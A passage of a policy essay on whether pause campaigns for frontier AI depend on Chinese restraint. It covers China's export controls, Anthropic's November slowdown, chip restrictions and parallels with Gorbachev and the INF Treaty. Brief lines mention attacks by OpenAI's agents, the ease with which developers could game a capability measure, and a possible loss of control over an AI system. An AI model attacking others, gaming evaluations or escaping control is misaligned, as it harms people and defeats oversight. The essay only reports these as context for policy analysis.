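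| 25–26 September | Dialogue and incident channel | Yes, to avoid accidents and learn about American ones | Cheap until China reports a serious incident |
| 16 October | Draft export controls | Yes, to keep technology from its rivals | None |
| November | Article in *Qiushi* | Yes | Cheap |
| 19 November | Call for human control, and agreement on military decisions | Yes, while nobody can check | Cheap |

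The export controls are the easiest of China's answers to misread as a sacrifice, because Chinese companies could lose foreign business. Even a government racing to stay ahead would be glad to keep its best technology at home, as the United States does with chips. The controls would also leave companies free to train any model they liked inside China.

The safety framework and the *Qiushi* article are a little more informative than the summit statements, because both were probably meant at least partly for Chinese readers. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have less reason to warn its own officials and companies about recursive self-improvement. The two documents suggest the fear is real, but they do not show that Beijing would accept slower growth or a weaker position to reduce it. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the spread of AI one of its main development strategies.

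China could send a better signal without stopping any training. If it required its companies to report dangerous incidents, as Gong proposed, and passed the most serious reports to Washington, it would reveal weaknesses that a rival could use, which a government bent on winning would be reluctant to do. A Chinese company could also give foreign evaluators the access that Anthropic promised to outsiders, although its government might forbid it.

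American actions gave Beijing little reason for restraint. In less than three months, Washington accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying and tightened chip restrictions, and Trump spoke of AI as a contest with one winner. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said officials in Beijing see irony in an American request for cooperation that comes with limits on computing power. The restrictions may still be justified on security grounds, but they make it harder for Chinese officials to argue that China would get something in return for restraint.

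### Whether the campaigns depend on Beijing

The claim that pause campaigns depend on signals they cannot produce rests on three assumptions: that Washington will slow AI development only if it expects China to do the same, that only acts that require a real sacrifice from China could create that expectation, and that campaigners cannot bring those acts about.

The events of autumn 2026 support the assumption that the campaigners lack influence in Beijing. Chinese officials responded to Amodei within two days, and state media discussed him for weeks, but they had no obvious reason to answer a few dozen marchers in San Francisco. Even company heads, who get far more attention from China than protesters do, won no concession.

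It is less clear that Washington needs costly signals before it cooperates. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military AI despite deep distrust. Good verification could replace some trust, as it did in the INF Treaty, but nobody has shown that it would work well enough for a limit on AI training.

The assumption about Washington's motives is the weakest. Johnson and Bessent cite China as their reason for opposing a moratorium, but Trump also dismisses the danger and thinks regulation harms innovation. Chinese restraint would remove the best argument against a pause, but if Trump means this, even a sincere Chinese offer might fail, as Gorbachev's test moratorium did when Reagan wanted to go on testing.

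Washington may therefore be the more reluctant party. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump warned against regulation. These public statements don't establish that the United States is the obstacle, because Xi's request committed him to nothing and he did not offer to limit Chinese companies. But the United States has not tested him by proposing such limits. Campaigners can demand that it do so without having any influence in Beijing.

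Campaigners can also press Washington to move first. Opponents would object that a unilateral halt would let China pull ahead, and today's movement is too small to win one. A public offer to limit AI if China does the same is more realistic, because an American government could make it without trusting China. The zero option, which protest helped to produce, was an offer of this kind. The American government has made no such offer on AI.

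The offer would have to give China something it wanted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to threaten China with "throttling", and to give that up in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing. NATO's double-track decision similarly combined a threat with an offer.

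NATO's threat helped because its governments were prepared to give up the missiles and Gorbachev badly wanted them removed. Chip restrictions could serve the same purpose only if Washington were willing to relax them. Amodei and Bessent want to keep them to preserve the American lead, which leaves much less to trade. Access to American chips may also be becoming less valuable to China. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought it was many years from succeeding. If he is right, the chips will give Washington strong leverage for some time.

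Companies can slow down without waiting for either government, and Anthropic did so in November. This is the best counterexample to the dependence argument, since Anthropic accepted a disadvantage with no promise from China. There is no good evidence that campaigners caused the slowdown. Amodei said he changed his mind because of recursive self-improvement and the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and he still rejects the pause proposed in 2023. But staff and customers who fear AI could plausibly put a company under pressure that a president would ignore.

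The delay was also small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News in September that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries kept going. A company can probably wait a few weeks on its own, but the longer it waits, the more it needs its American competitors, and then its Chinese ones, to wait as well.

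Chinese commentators were unimpressed by the companies. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic's delay narrowly proved him wrong within three months. Beijing would have had more reason to take notice if Anthropic had not also been asking for tighter controls on China. Campaigners who want China to reciprocate therefore have good reason to keep their demand for a slowdown separate from demands to widen the American lead, even though they would lose allies in Washington by doing so.

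So the dependence argument is right about a long, binding halt by both countries, which requires Chinese acts that campaigners have no known way to cause. It is wrong about much of what might come before, including a conditional American offer, mandatory evaluators at American companies and short delays, because those would be worth having even if China never responded. For now, the campaigns mainly lack support at home.

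### What differs from 1985

The comparison with Gorbachev may make Chinese restraint look more likely than it is, because China has an economic incentive to keep developing AI. The SS-20 earned the Soviet Union nothing, and Gorbachev believed the arms race was holding back the Soviet economy, whereas Chinese leaders expect AI to help theirs grow. Local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, and the central government urges manufacturers to adopt the technology. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing does not want to jeopardise after years of narrowing the gap.

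China is also catching up, whereas the Soviet Union gave up a lead in intermediate-range missiles. A country that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to postpone negotiations. Gorbachev feared that his country would fall further behind. A Chinese leader might come to fear the same if American companies used AI to speed up their research and pulled away. Chip controls would make such a gap more likely, which is the best argument that pressure could eventually lead to a deal.

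That argument has a serious weakness, because the pressure would work by letting American AI race ahead, which the campaigns exist to stop. Western missiles could stay in their bunkers during negotiations, but more capable AI systems might become dangerous before China agreed to anything.

Restraint would also be harder to check. Inspectors could count INF missiles, but an AI agreement would need to limit what models can do. Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. OpenAI's suggested measure would not solve this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. Rival countries would have more to gain from gaming it than companies in the same country.

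China also has no new leader, unlike the Soviet Union in 1985. Xi has led the country since 2012 and helped to build the strategy that a pause would interrupt. He could still change his mind, and his power would let him act quickly, as Gorbachev's did. An accident might give him a reason. Chernobyl weakened Soviet resistance to inspection, and a serious loss of control over an AI system could have a similar effect in China or the United States. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks neither government is ready for such an accident.

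Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could start by checking whether the incident channel works.
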